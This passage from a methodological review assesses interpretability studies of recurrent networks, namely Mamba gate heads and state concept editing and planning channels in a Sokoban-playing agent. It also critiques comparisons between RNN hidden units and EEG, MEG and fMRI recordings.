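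The contrast with Mamba-1 is weaker than it appears because the two interventions differed. The Mamba-1 intervention set the whole gate value to zero, including the part that comes from $b$, while the Mamba-2 intervention made a milder change by removing only $u_t$. That was still the right change for Mamba-2 taken alone. The constant $b$ cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, so the label depends only on $u_t$.

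Removing the specialists also impaired a task that has little to do with boundaries, retrieving a fact hidden in a text of 1,024 tokens. The models succeeded in all 30 trials when intact and in none without the specialists. Removing one random set of the same size made no difference. A stricter control removed other units with strong gate activation. Retrieval survived this in Mamba-2 but collapsed in Mamba-1, so in Mamba-1 it does not depend on the specialists alone.

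Jiang and Zhang suspect that sharing a gate forces each Mamba-2 head to handle several kinds of boundary at once, so that the sets of heads handling each kind overlap. When they grouped Mamba-1 channels at random to imitate this, the proportions of specialists hardly changed, so coarser units alone do not explain the difference. The shared gate may still be the cause, but the two models also differ in other ways, including their training data.

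Their practical advice is easy to follow. After locating a set of units with one probe, a researcher can run a second probe of a different kind and ablate the units that only one of the two probes selected.

Some studies of Mamba localise computation far less precisely. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) selected 668 of 768 candidate parts of the activity, based on how much they varied and what happened when they were removed. Multiplying the selected parts by two or five improved performance by 8.27% on average across seven models and six benchmarks. The gain shows that the scaled activity affects the output, but because 87% of the candidates were selected, the result gives little evidence of where a computation takes place.

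### Concepts held in Mamba's state

Mamba's recurrent state can also carry ideas that the text never mentions. To add "Canada" to "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", a model has to work out where the Space Needle is. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, tracked the word "Seattle" through Mamba-2 as the model read this prompt.

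They compared the recurrent state, which passes from token to token, with the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer at a single token. To translate either one into words, they computed the matrix of derivatives of the model's final-layer activity with respect to it, averaged over 1,000 passages of text. Multiplying the state by this average matrix gives a vector that the model's output weights can turn into a ranking of words. Unlike a probe, the method needs no training on labelled concepts.

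In one layer's state, "Seattle" ranked first from the end of "Needle" to the last word of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model read "its northern border", then ranked first again at the end. A plot of the residual stream alone would have made it look as if the model had lost the city and computed it again.

Wang and Reid also give an example in which the residual stream revealed a concept that the state did not. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared late in the residual stream and never entered the state's top 100, yet the model answered correctly. They chose both examples by hand, so a broader comparison is more informative. In Mamba-2, the state revealed known intermediate concepts better than the residual stream did on all six kinds of task. The gap was large for arithmetic (0.795 against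 0.460 on a scale from 0 to 1) and small for poetry (0.101 against 0.029).

A test with lists of 80 words measured how much earlier text remains readable. Towards the end of a list, about seven earlier words each ranked among the top five in at least one layer of the state. This count depends heavily on the number of layers examined, so it is a poor estimate of the model's total memory. In Mamba-2, it rose from 3.1 to 6.7 when the researchers examined 63 layers instead of 23.

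Wang and Reid then edited the activity to replace one concept with another. With $a$ and $b$ as the directions for the old and new concepts, both of length 1, their preferred edit is

$$x' = x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

The absolute value matters because the state can point away from $a$. If $x \cdot a$ is −0.5, the formula without the absolute value would push the state away from the new concept.

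This worked well when the model only had to name the concept. In Mamba-2, editing the state and the residual stream together put the new word among the five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials, compared with 114 for an earlier method that exchanges the two coordinates. The new edits also changed the activity by different amounts than the earlier method did, which may explain part of the gain. Editing the state alone also worked. Naming is a fairly weak test, however, because the method derives each direction from its effect on the output. Pushing along the direction for "Brazil" should therefore make "Brazil" more likely whether or not the model normally stores the concept there.

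Questions about the concept are more demanding. If a prompt asks for Einstein's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the model should answer "Isaac". Often it produced the new concept instead, as if answering "Newton". In Mamba-3, editing the state alone gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, but editing the state and the residual stream together never did. The residual-stream edit interfered with the state edit, but the experiment does not show why.

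The low success rate is partly due to the models' own limits. Without any edit, Mamba-3 answered only 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, and nobody checked whether it could answer the substituted ones, so some of the failures may come from missing knowledge rather than a badly placed edit.

### A plan laid out like the board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid of walls and floor. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent agent, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, that plays the game very well. The agent learns only from rewards and has no built-in simulator for trying out moves. It does better when given extra computation before its first move, which suggests that it plans.

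The most studied version has three LSTM layers and runs through them three times per move, with each run called a tick. The state has the same layout as the board, and each layer has 32 hidden units for every square. Within a layer, the units in the same position on every square form a channel and share their weights. Researchers looking for a plan that involves a particular square can therefore look at that square's units.

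Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested two templates. For each square, one gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each template's value can be up, down, left, right or never. The labels come from what the agent went on to do, so these templates describe the agent's future actions instead of past input.

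Linear probes on the cell state could decode both. Probes on a three-by-three patch of squares in the last layer had an F1 score of about 0.87 for each direction of the agent's movement. F1 combines the share of predicted moves that are right with the share of actual moves that the probe detects. Probes on the same patch of the visible board scored between 0.33 and 0.35. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, because the cell state at one square already contains information from the rest of the board, which the visible patch lacks.

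### Watching the plan form

To see the plan develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 extra ticks. The decoded plans became steadily more accurate. The board stayed the same while the agent stood still, so the improvement could not have come from new input.

In individual examples, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. Sometimes a route ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it. These examples are suggestive, but the researchers picked them for illustration, mostly from levels they had designed for that purpose.

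A sharper test used levels with one box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor and another box at the far end. The obvious first push permanently blocks the corridor. If the agent searches square by square, it should take longer to notice the problem in longer corridors. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no thinking steps for corridors of length 2, one for length 4, two for length 10 and three for length 14.

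*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of probe to new Sokoban agents that make a single pass per move. A four-layer agent had the more complete plan at first, but a two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves and performed almost as well. This fits the idea that a recurrent agent can spread its planning over time, though the researchers only decoded the plans and did not alter them.

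### Changing the plan

To make the agent represent a square as "never" or "up", Bush and colleagues added the probe's weight vector for that class to the cell state at that square. They built levels with a short route and a long one, marked squares on the short route as "never", and marked the start of the long route with the matching direction. The intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives success rates as percentages.

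| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most columns, though their success rates varied, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Disturbing the squares on the short route is apparently enough to send the agent the other way fairly often. The box routes in layer 3 give the clearest evidence, because random vectors hardly ever worked there. The 200 levels of each type are not fully independent, since they are rotated and mirrored versions of 25 designs.

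In a further experiment, the agent solved none of 200 corridor levels without time to think. Adding the correct direction at a single square near the entrance made it solve levels that it otherwise failed. This is hard to explain by disturbance, because random damage might put an agent off a route but would rarely help it solve a puzzle.

The effects also differed between layers. In layer 2, adding the vector for stepping into the corridor worked well, while adding the vector for pushing the box aside worked no better than adding a random vector. In layer 3, the box vector worked better than the corridor vector. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent detects conflicts between its plans in or just after layer 2 and still revises the box's route in layer 3.

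### Reading the plan without a probe

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that the plan can be read without training anything. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of another DRC agent and found that many represent movement in one direction. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent's plan includes pushing a box to the right from there. They classed 59 channels as path channels and the other 37 as non-path channels, including 21 that they could not interpret.

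To test this division, they erased only what a channel carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute the channel's activity from everything else. This removes the channel's memory but keeps its values close to normal. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of a random 37 of them lowered it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. The path channels therefore hold most, but not quite all, of the long-term plan.

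Taufeeque and colleagues averaged channel activity around the agent's own moves, using squares that two boxes cross one after the other in different directions and setting $t = 0$ at the first crossing. A long-term channel for the second direction was active well before $t = 0$, but the short-term channel for that direction became active only after the first box had moved on. The weights explain this delay, because the short-term channel for the first move suppresses a gate of the short-term channel for the second until the agent has made the first move. Someone who plotted only the short-term channel would have concluded that the agent plans the second push much later than it does.

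The researchers then edited channels to change the agent's next action, and compared the results with those of edits along probe directions. The next-action channels in the table collect the agent's immediate move from the longer plan.

| Activity edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled over the board | 99.7 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Probe direction for box movement | 82.5 |
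| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Probe direction for agent movement | 20.7 |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The results support this well for the agent's movement, but for boxes the gap of about four points is barely larger than the uncertainty. The near-perfect score of the next-action channels is unsurprising because they feed the decision almost directly.

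The findings also differ on how the plan is carried between steps. Bush and colleagues read and edited the cell state. In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, replacing the cell state with its mean at the start of every move lowered performance by only 21%, but doing the same to the hidden output left it unable to solve any level. The two results are compatible, because a change to the cell state passes into the hidden output at the same tick. But they suggest that a plan decodable from the cell state may reach the next step mostly through the hidden output.

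Because single channels stand for directions, Taufeeque and colleagues could read part of the algorithm from the weights between them. Some weights extend a route by one square per application, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases it. When two routes compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Each of these claims makes predictions, and the researchers tested several:

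- Removing the weights between the "down" and "right" channels left two equally good routes active side by side.
- Turning the negative activity at a wall positive produced a plan that ran straight through the wall.
- Strengthening the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on boards of 10 by 10.

The first two tests used single levels built to show the effect. The third is more impressive because it improved the agent far outside its training range, although the larger board required replacing the layer that normally picks the action. Four other agents trained from different random starts had the same kinds of weights.

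A recent experiment suggests which parts of this work are hard. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not their results. On average the team recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. It was better at finding representations with probes than at designing interventions, and it did not find that the network searches from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered at most a fifth of the findings. Judging by their records, they chose unsuitable probe targets early on, which undermined their later analysis of planning and their interventions.

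### How far each study narrowed things down

| Network | What the interventions located | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM language model | Two units that carry a subject's number past another noun | Whether unit 1150 controls their gates |
| Mamba-2, text boundaries | Heads that affect the loss and the retrieval of facts | Which function of those heads matters, and how many other sets would do as well |
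| Mamba, concepts in the state | Directions that make the model name a concept | How the model uses a concept to answer a question |
| Sokoban agent | Channels that hold the plan, and some of the weights that build it | The role of the uninterpreted channels |

The LSTM result is clear largely because of the test sentences. When the two nouns differ in number, the units that follow the latest noun favour the wrong verb, so the network has to rely on whatever still carries the subject's number. Jiang and Zhang instead measured the loss on ordinary text, and a head can affect that loss for many reasons. Testing Mamba-2 on sentences or documents in which only the boundary response gives the right prediction might narrow down that response's role.

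The intervention on the Sokoban agent relied heavily on the layout of the agent's state, which let the researchers target one square and one direction with an edit and check whether the agent's route changed at that square. A language model's state has no comparable layout.

The comparison of rival sets that exposed the problem in Mamba-2 would be worth repeating in the Sokoban agent, where probes and manual inspection select overlapping but different channels. If the channels that only the probes select are mere correlates, as Taufeeque and colleagues argue, ablating them should barely change the agent's play.

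## Comparing hidden units with recorded brain responses

The expected pattern for a hidden unit can also come from a brain recording. If researchers train the network to output the recorded waveform, some resemblance is built in. A match is stronger evidence if they train the network on a task, such as recognising words, and compare its hidden units with the recording only afterwards.

### Networks trained to output the waveform

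O'Reilly, Wehrman and Sowman (2022), in *A Guided Tutorial on Modelling Human Event-Related Potentials with Recurrent Neural Networks*, modelled the P300 with data from the *ERP CORE* oddball experiment. They used event-related averages from one electrode in 34 people. Each person contributed 25 averages, one for each combination of target letter and displayed letter, for a total of 850 training waveforms. The network has four recurrent layers of 64 hidden units and one output unit that produces a voltage every 10 milliseconds.

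The network has two input channels. One switches to 1 for 200 milliseconds when a target appears, and the other does the same for a nontarget. The network therefore only ever receives two different inputs and can produce only two waveforms. Training minimised the squared error, and the best output for each input is the mean of the $n$ training waveforms $y_i(t)$ paired with it:

$$\arg\min_{o(t)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i(t) - o(t)\big)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i(t)$$

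A well-trained network has to reproduce the average P300, whatever its hidden units do.

Cross-validation is a weak test here. O'Reilly and colleagues repeatedly left out one target combination and one nontarget combination, and the network's outputs matched the average waveforms for the left-out combinations with an $r^2$ above 0.95. But the input doesn't identify the letters, so the network had already seen the inputs for both combinations in training. The result mainly shows that the average waveforms for different letters are similar.

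The separate channels also give the network the result of a comparison that participants had to make themselves, between the letter on the screen and the target letter for that block. Calling any of the network's hidden units a target detector would therefore be misleading. Each channel has its own weights, so the first layer would respond differently to targets and nontargets even before training.

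O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that the differences after the stimulus ends are more likely to reflect how the network processes the two conditions. But recurrence alone could produce such differences. Suppose a unit keeps 80% of its value at each step and has a weight of 1 from the target channel and 0.5 from the nontarget channel. At the end of a 20-step stimulus, its activity is 4.9 for a target and 2.5 for a nontarget, and five steps later the two activities still differ by 0.8. Giving the network the displayed letter and the target letter as separate inputs would require it to compare them itself.

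### Counting units by peak time

O'Reilly and colleagues sorted all 256 hidden units by the time of their highest activity:

| Time of peak | Units, target input | Units, nontarget input |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stimulus | 14 | 22 |
| 0–100 ms | 36 | 64 |
| 100–200 ms | 7 | 9 |
| 200–300 ms | 47 | 17 |
| 300–400 ms | 30 | 24 |
| 400–600 ms | 45 | 50 |
| After 600 ms | 15 | 10 |
| No peak | 62 | 60 |

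They link the 47 units that peak between 200 and 300 milliseconds after a target to the onset of the P300. The first row shows that the counts mix the timing of responses with their size, which is a reason for caution. Both inputs are zero before the stimulus, so every unit must have the same activity in both conditions until then. At least eight units still change category, because their larger response to targets later in the epoch exceeds their early maximum, which is the same in both conditions.

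The researchers then compared peak amplitudes with t-tests. In the first layer, 28 units peaked between 200 and 300 milliseconds for targets and 13 did so for nontargets. The amplitudes differed significantly ($t(39) = 5.289$, $p < 0.0001$). The 39 degrees of freedom are 28 + 13 − 2, so the researchers treated each unit as an independent sample.

The t-test treats the units as independent samples, but they share inputs, and training adjusted them together to fit the same waveforms. The same unit can also belong to both groups, which this kind of t-test does not allow for. The researchers measured every unit in the layer, so there was no larger set of units in this network to generalise to. It would be more interesting to know whether other networks show the same difference, and in that comparison each network would count as one sample. O'Reilly and colleagues note that different random starts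 can lead to quite different solutions. They fixed the random seed, which makes their result repeatable but doesn't show that it is typical.

They also suggest that the last layer's units may resemble the brain sources that together generate the scalp voltage. However, one recorded curve cannot determine 64 hidden curves. Changes in the units can cancel in the output, so networks with very different "sources" could fit the P300 equally well.

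### "Danger" and "safety" units

In *Decoding violated sensory expectations from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised mice*, O'Reilly, Angsuwatanakul and Wehrman (2022) give the units names that imply much more than the evidence supports. They trained networks of the same size on recordings from 14 mice. Each input was a pair of tones. The first was either the standard tone (10 kHz at 80 decibels) or a rarer one that was higher, lower, louder or quieter, and the second was always the standard.

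The researchers trained five networks and analysed the one that fitted best. They called 13 units "safety" units because their activity peaked 50 to 150 milliseconds after a tone ended, and 8 units "danger" units because their activity peaked 150 to 450 milliseconds after. The names come from the idea that inconspicuous sounds signal safety and striking ones signal possible danger. But the mice were anaesthetised, and the experiment did not measure responses to danger.

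The network also had no record of the tones before each pair, so it had no way to detect whether the first tone was unexpected. It could only learn which waveform went with which sound. A simulation by the researchers fits this explanation. The rare tones in training, at 7.5 and 12.5 kHz, both produced the late response, but tones of 5 and 15 kHz, which differ even more from the standard, did not. Louder tones also produced it, including one louder than any in training. A neutral name such as "late-peaking units" would fit these results better.

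### Lags in a network fitted to brain scans

Predicting responses to new stimuli can be a harder test for networks trained on brain data. Güçlü and van Gerven trained networks to predict functional MRI (fMRI) signals, which reflect changes in blood oxygen, while people watched videos. On test data, the predictions of their best recurrent network had a median correlation of 0.16 with the recorded signals when its input described the meaning of the scenes, compared with 0.12 for the best linear model.

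Güçlü and van Gerven then found the lag at which each hidden unit correlated most strongly with the input. Most lags were no longer than 20 seconds, which probably reflects the slow response of blood flow. The average was 9.6 seconds for the network that received semantic features and 4.9 seconds for one that received simple visual features. They point out that objects stay in view longer than individual edges do, so this difference may come from the videos rather than from the brain keeping meaning for longer than visual detail. They also warn that some of the longest lags may be artefacts of the model or its training.

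### Networks trained on a task first

If a network and a listener receive the same speech, their activity can match simply because both follow the sound. If a hidden unit correlates with loudness at 0.7, a brain signal correlates with loudness at 0.3, and the two have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.21. This match is not evidence about what the network has learned or how the brain processes speech.

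If a trained network matches brain recordings better than both the input and an untrained network do, the match is evidence about what the network learned. A claim about the brain requires more evidence, because different mechanisms can produce similar activity. It helps to compare networks based on different hypotheses and see which fits the brain data best.

### Phonetic structure in EARSHOT

In *EARSHOT*, Magnuson, You and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 512 LSTM units to recognise 1,000 words spoken by ten synthetic voices. The input was a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each sound frequency, in steps of 10 milliseconds. Each word's target output was an arbitrary pattern of 300 numbers standing in for its meaning. The network recognised 88% of the recordings it had trained on, 67% of the words left out of training for a familiar voice, and 33% of the words spoken by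 an unfamiliar voice.

Nothing in the training identified phonemes, the individual speech sounds. To test whether the units distinguished them anyway, the researchers scored each unit's selectivity for each of 39 phonemes. The score is the number of other phonemes that produced a weaker response in the unit, by at least a set threshold. A unit that responded that much more strongly to "p" than to every other phoneme would score 38 for "p". The researchers found 239 units that were selective for some phonemes, often for groups that sound alike.

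The brain data came from electrodes placed directly on the superior temporal gyrus, a part of the cortex involved in speech perception. The researchers calculated how differently the network responded to each pair of phonemes, did the same for the electrodes, and correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation was 0.607 for phonemes and 0.895 for 14 phonetic features, such as "nasal" or "voiced".

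The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the features overlap. For example, "low" and "front" both apply only to vowels and share two of them. Any system that responds consistently to individual phonemes will therefore tend to respond similarly to these two features. The significance test shuffled the features in one of the two datasets, which destroyed this overlap. The test therefore could not show how much the overlap contributed to the figure.

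Magnuson and colleagues also compared the network and the brain data with a table of each phoneme's features. The table correlated with the brain data at 0.652, slightly better than the network did, and with the network at 0.487. If all three correlations cover the same pairs of phonemes, the network and the brain would still correlate at about 0.44 after accounting for the table. They may therefore share structure beyond the standard features, though this could just be finer acoustic detail. Running the same analysis on the spectrogram and on untrained networks would help determine whether it is.

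The selectivity scores also leave out much of the units' activity over time. According to the main paper, they cover the first 100 milliseconds after a phoneme begins. The *Supplementary Materials* (2020) give a window of 60 milliseconds and a different threshold, chosen to make selectivity about as sparse as in the human data. Only about a quarter of the units had clearly time-locked responses, while about 35% responded with a delay and 29% had more complex time courses.

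Magnuson and colleagues make a good case that a network can develop phonetic structure without phonetic labels, but they do not conclude that the brain uses the same mechanism. The scores also do not show that the network needs this structure to recognise words. Researchers could test this by ablating the units selective for nasal sounds, for instance, and checking whether words containing those sounds become harder to recognise.

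The output a network is trained to produce also affects which features it learns. In *A tale of two lexica*, Avcu, Hwang and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs on the same spoken words but with different outputs. Features from a network that learned how words are articulated worked poorly for classifying their meanings, and vice versa.

### Predicting brain activity from the sum of the units

*Recurrent neural networks as neuro-computational models of human speech recognition* (Brodbeck, Hannagan and colleagues, 2025) compared successors to EARSHOT with the time course of brain activity. Eighteen people heard 1,000 words while magnetoencephalography (MEG) measured the magnetic fields their brains produced. The networks learned 2,934 words, spoken by 15 synthetic voices and the human speaker from the experiment.

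The researchers reduced the hidden units to two signals, their total absolute activity and the total of all increases in it:

$$m_t = \sum_j |h_{t,j}|, \qquad u_t = \sum_j \max\big(0,\ |h_{t,j}| - |h_{t-1,j}|\big)$$

They then used temporal response functions to test whether these signals improved predictions of held-out MEG data. The baseline already had 17 predictors: eight for the sound's intensity in different frequency bands, eight for its onsets in those bands, and one for word onsets.

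Brodbeck and colleagues summed the units' activity for two reasons. First, MEG measures the combined activity of many neurons. Second, if every unit has its own weight in the regression, a few units that resemble the brain signal by chance can produce a good prediction. This may be why even untrained networks sometimes predict brain activity well. The drawback is that the result does not apply to any particular unit.

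All the networks improved on the acoustic baseline, but those that recognised words best did not necessarily predict brain activity best. With 2,048 hidden units, every type of network misrecognised at most 10% of the recordings it had trained on. In this first comparison, however, a smaller network of 512 units with a separate output for each word predicted the MEG data best.

Networks that had to output a position in a space of word meanings generally did worse. After hearing the first sounds of "valley", people also consider "value", "valet" and "valid". A network with a separate output for each word can activate all four, but a network that outputs a position in the space of meanings can give only one. The average of the four words' positions lies closest to "hence", "example" and "fact".

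To encourage this kind of competition, the researchers changed the training error:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \log \hat y_i + \frac{1}{c}\,(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat y_i)\right]$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the network's output for word $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. Dividing by $c$ reduces the penalty for activating wrong words. The reduced penalty applied until 100 milliseconds before the end of each word. It improved recognition of new recordings, and moderate values of $c$ generally improved prediction of brain activity too.

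The best network explained 11.2% more variance than the baseline. This is a relative gain, so if the baseline explained 5% of the variance, the network would raise it to about 5.6%. Adding phoneme onsets to the baseline gave a gain of 0.2%, and adding a measure of how unexpected each phoneme was gave another 0.4%. The comparison is uneven because the best network provided 64 signals, drawn from units that the researchers had sorted into 32 groups.

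The comparison of training errors is the most convincing part of the study. The networks received the same sounds, so the sounds alone cannot explain why some predicted brain activity better than others. But competition may not be the only reason for the improvement. The words from the MEG experiment were also in the training data, and with the original error the network identified them earlier than should be possible from their phonemes, apparently because it had memorised details of the recordings. Brodbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the new error may have helped by reducing the benefit of memorising.

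The match also doesn't show that the network and the brain respond at the same moment, because the temporal response functions could shift the network's signals by −100 to 1,000 milliseconds and change their shape to fit the MEG data.

### A shared delay of 140 milliseconds

*Human EEG and Recurrent Neural Networks Exhibit Common Temporal Dynamics During Speech* (Hashemnia, Grasse and colleagues, 2021) compares delays directly. The researchers played 25 recordings of two sentences each to 15 native English speakers and to Deep Speech, a network that converts speech to text. Only the network's fourth layer, an LSTM, is recurrent. They then measured how EEG and network activity followed increases in loudness.

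The EEG had a trough about 140 milliseconds after an increase and a peak at about 220. The LSTM layer, averaged over most of its units, also had a trough at 130 to 140 milliseconds, but no peak at 220. Hashemnia and colleagues note that the delay in EEG is usually explained by the time signals take to travel from the ear to the cortex, and that this explanation does not apply to a network. They suggest that the network's delay may come from the LSTM's gates.

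Averaging LSTM units creates a further problem because their signs are arbitrary. Reversing the sign of a unit's cell value and hidden output, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves the network's output unchanged but can completely change the average over units. The trough might therefore not appear in an equivalent network. Brodbeck and colleagues avoided this problem by using absolute values.

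The signs also complicate the comparison with 100 untrained networks. The average response of the untrained LSTM layers did not follow loudness at the two delays. But random weights make positive and negative responses about equally likely, so they could cancel out in the average even if every network followed loudness well. It would be fairer to compare the trained network with each untrained one, ignoring sign.

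The researchers also tested whether pairs of recordings that produced similar activity in the network did so in the brain. The untrained networks showed some similarity to the EEG, with a peak at about 7 Hz, fairly close to the rhythm of syllables in speech. The rhythm of the input can therefore pass through random weights and produce part of the match.

The trained network matched the EEG significantly better than the untrained ones only in the LSTM layer (p = 0.011). This p-value is just above the 0.01 threshold required by a Bonferroni correction for five layers. The next layer had a p-value of 0.07, so there is little evidence that the LSTM layer is special. Hashemnia and colleagues point out that its match could come from its position near the output instead of its recurrence.

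The order of several delays may be easier to interpret than a single delay. *Multi-talker speech comprehension at different temporal scales* (2026) fitted features from a hierarchical LSTM to listeners' EEG. Phoneme features fitted best within about 100 milliseconds of the end of a sentence, word features up to 200 milliseconds after it, and phrase and sentence features between 200 and 300. This fits the idea that the brain takes longer to process larger units. However, the delays come from the EEG fit and do not show that the LSTM processes these units in the same order.

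### Resemblance from the architecture

A network's design can make its activity resemble brain responses even if its training involves no brain data. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018), in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties*, studied PredNet, which learned to predict the next frame of videos from a camera mounted on a car. Activity in its error units rose briefly when an object appeared on a grey background and again when the object disappeared. A neuron in a monkey's visual cortex showed a similar pattern.

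PredNet's error units calculate the difference between the predicted and the actual input. Even a rule that always predicts the previous frame would produce this pattern:

$$e_t = x_t - x_{t-1}$$

If the input $x_t$ is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, the error is 1 when the object appears, 0 while it stays, and −1 when it disappears. PredNet splits positive and negative errors between separate units, so both changes produce positive activity. Lotter and colleagues found similar responses in other kinds of units, but those units receive the error signals.

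*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* (2026) compares recurrent networks with fMRI data from 100 adults. Neighbouring brain locations had similar weights in the main components of hidden activity only when the network's design took account of the brain's spatial layout, so this part of the resemblance comes from the design. On a scale where 0 means no such similarity, these networks scored 0.18 and the others −0.01.

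### Matching interventions

Lotter and colleagues also compared the effects of disrupting the network and the brain. Many neurons in the first visual area of the cortex respond less to a long bar than to a short one. This effect weakened in monkeys when other researchers temporarily cooled the second visual area, which sends feedback to the first. Lotter and colleagues removed the corresponding feedback in PredNet by setting its weights to zero. In the network's second layer, which they compare to the first visual area, the effect fell by a median of 16% in the error units and by 33% in the units whose activity the network tries to predict. In the layer's LSTM units, the change was small and not significant.

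This is better evidence than similar response curves, because it shows that feedback contributes to the effect in both systems. It doesn't show that the brain's feedback carries predictions, since a network whose feedback simply suppresses responses to long bars might behave the same way. An experiment in which a long bar is harder to predict than a short one could help distinguish the two explanations.
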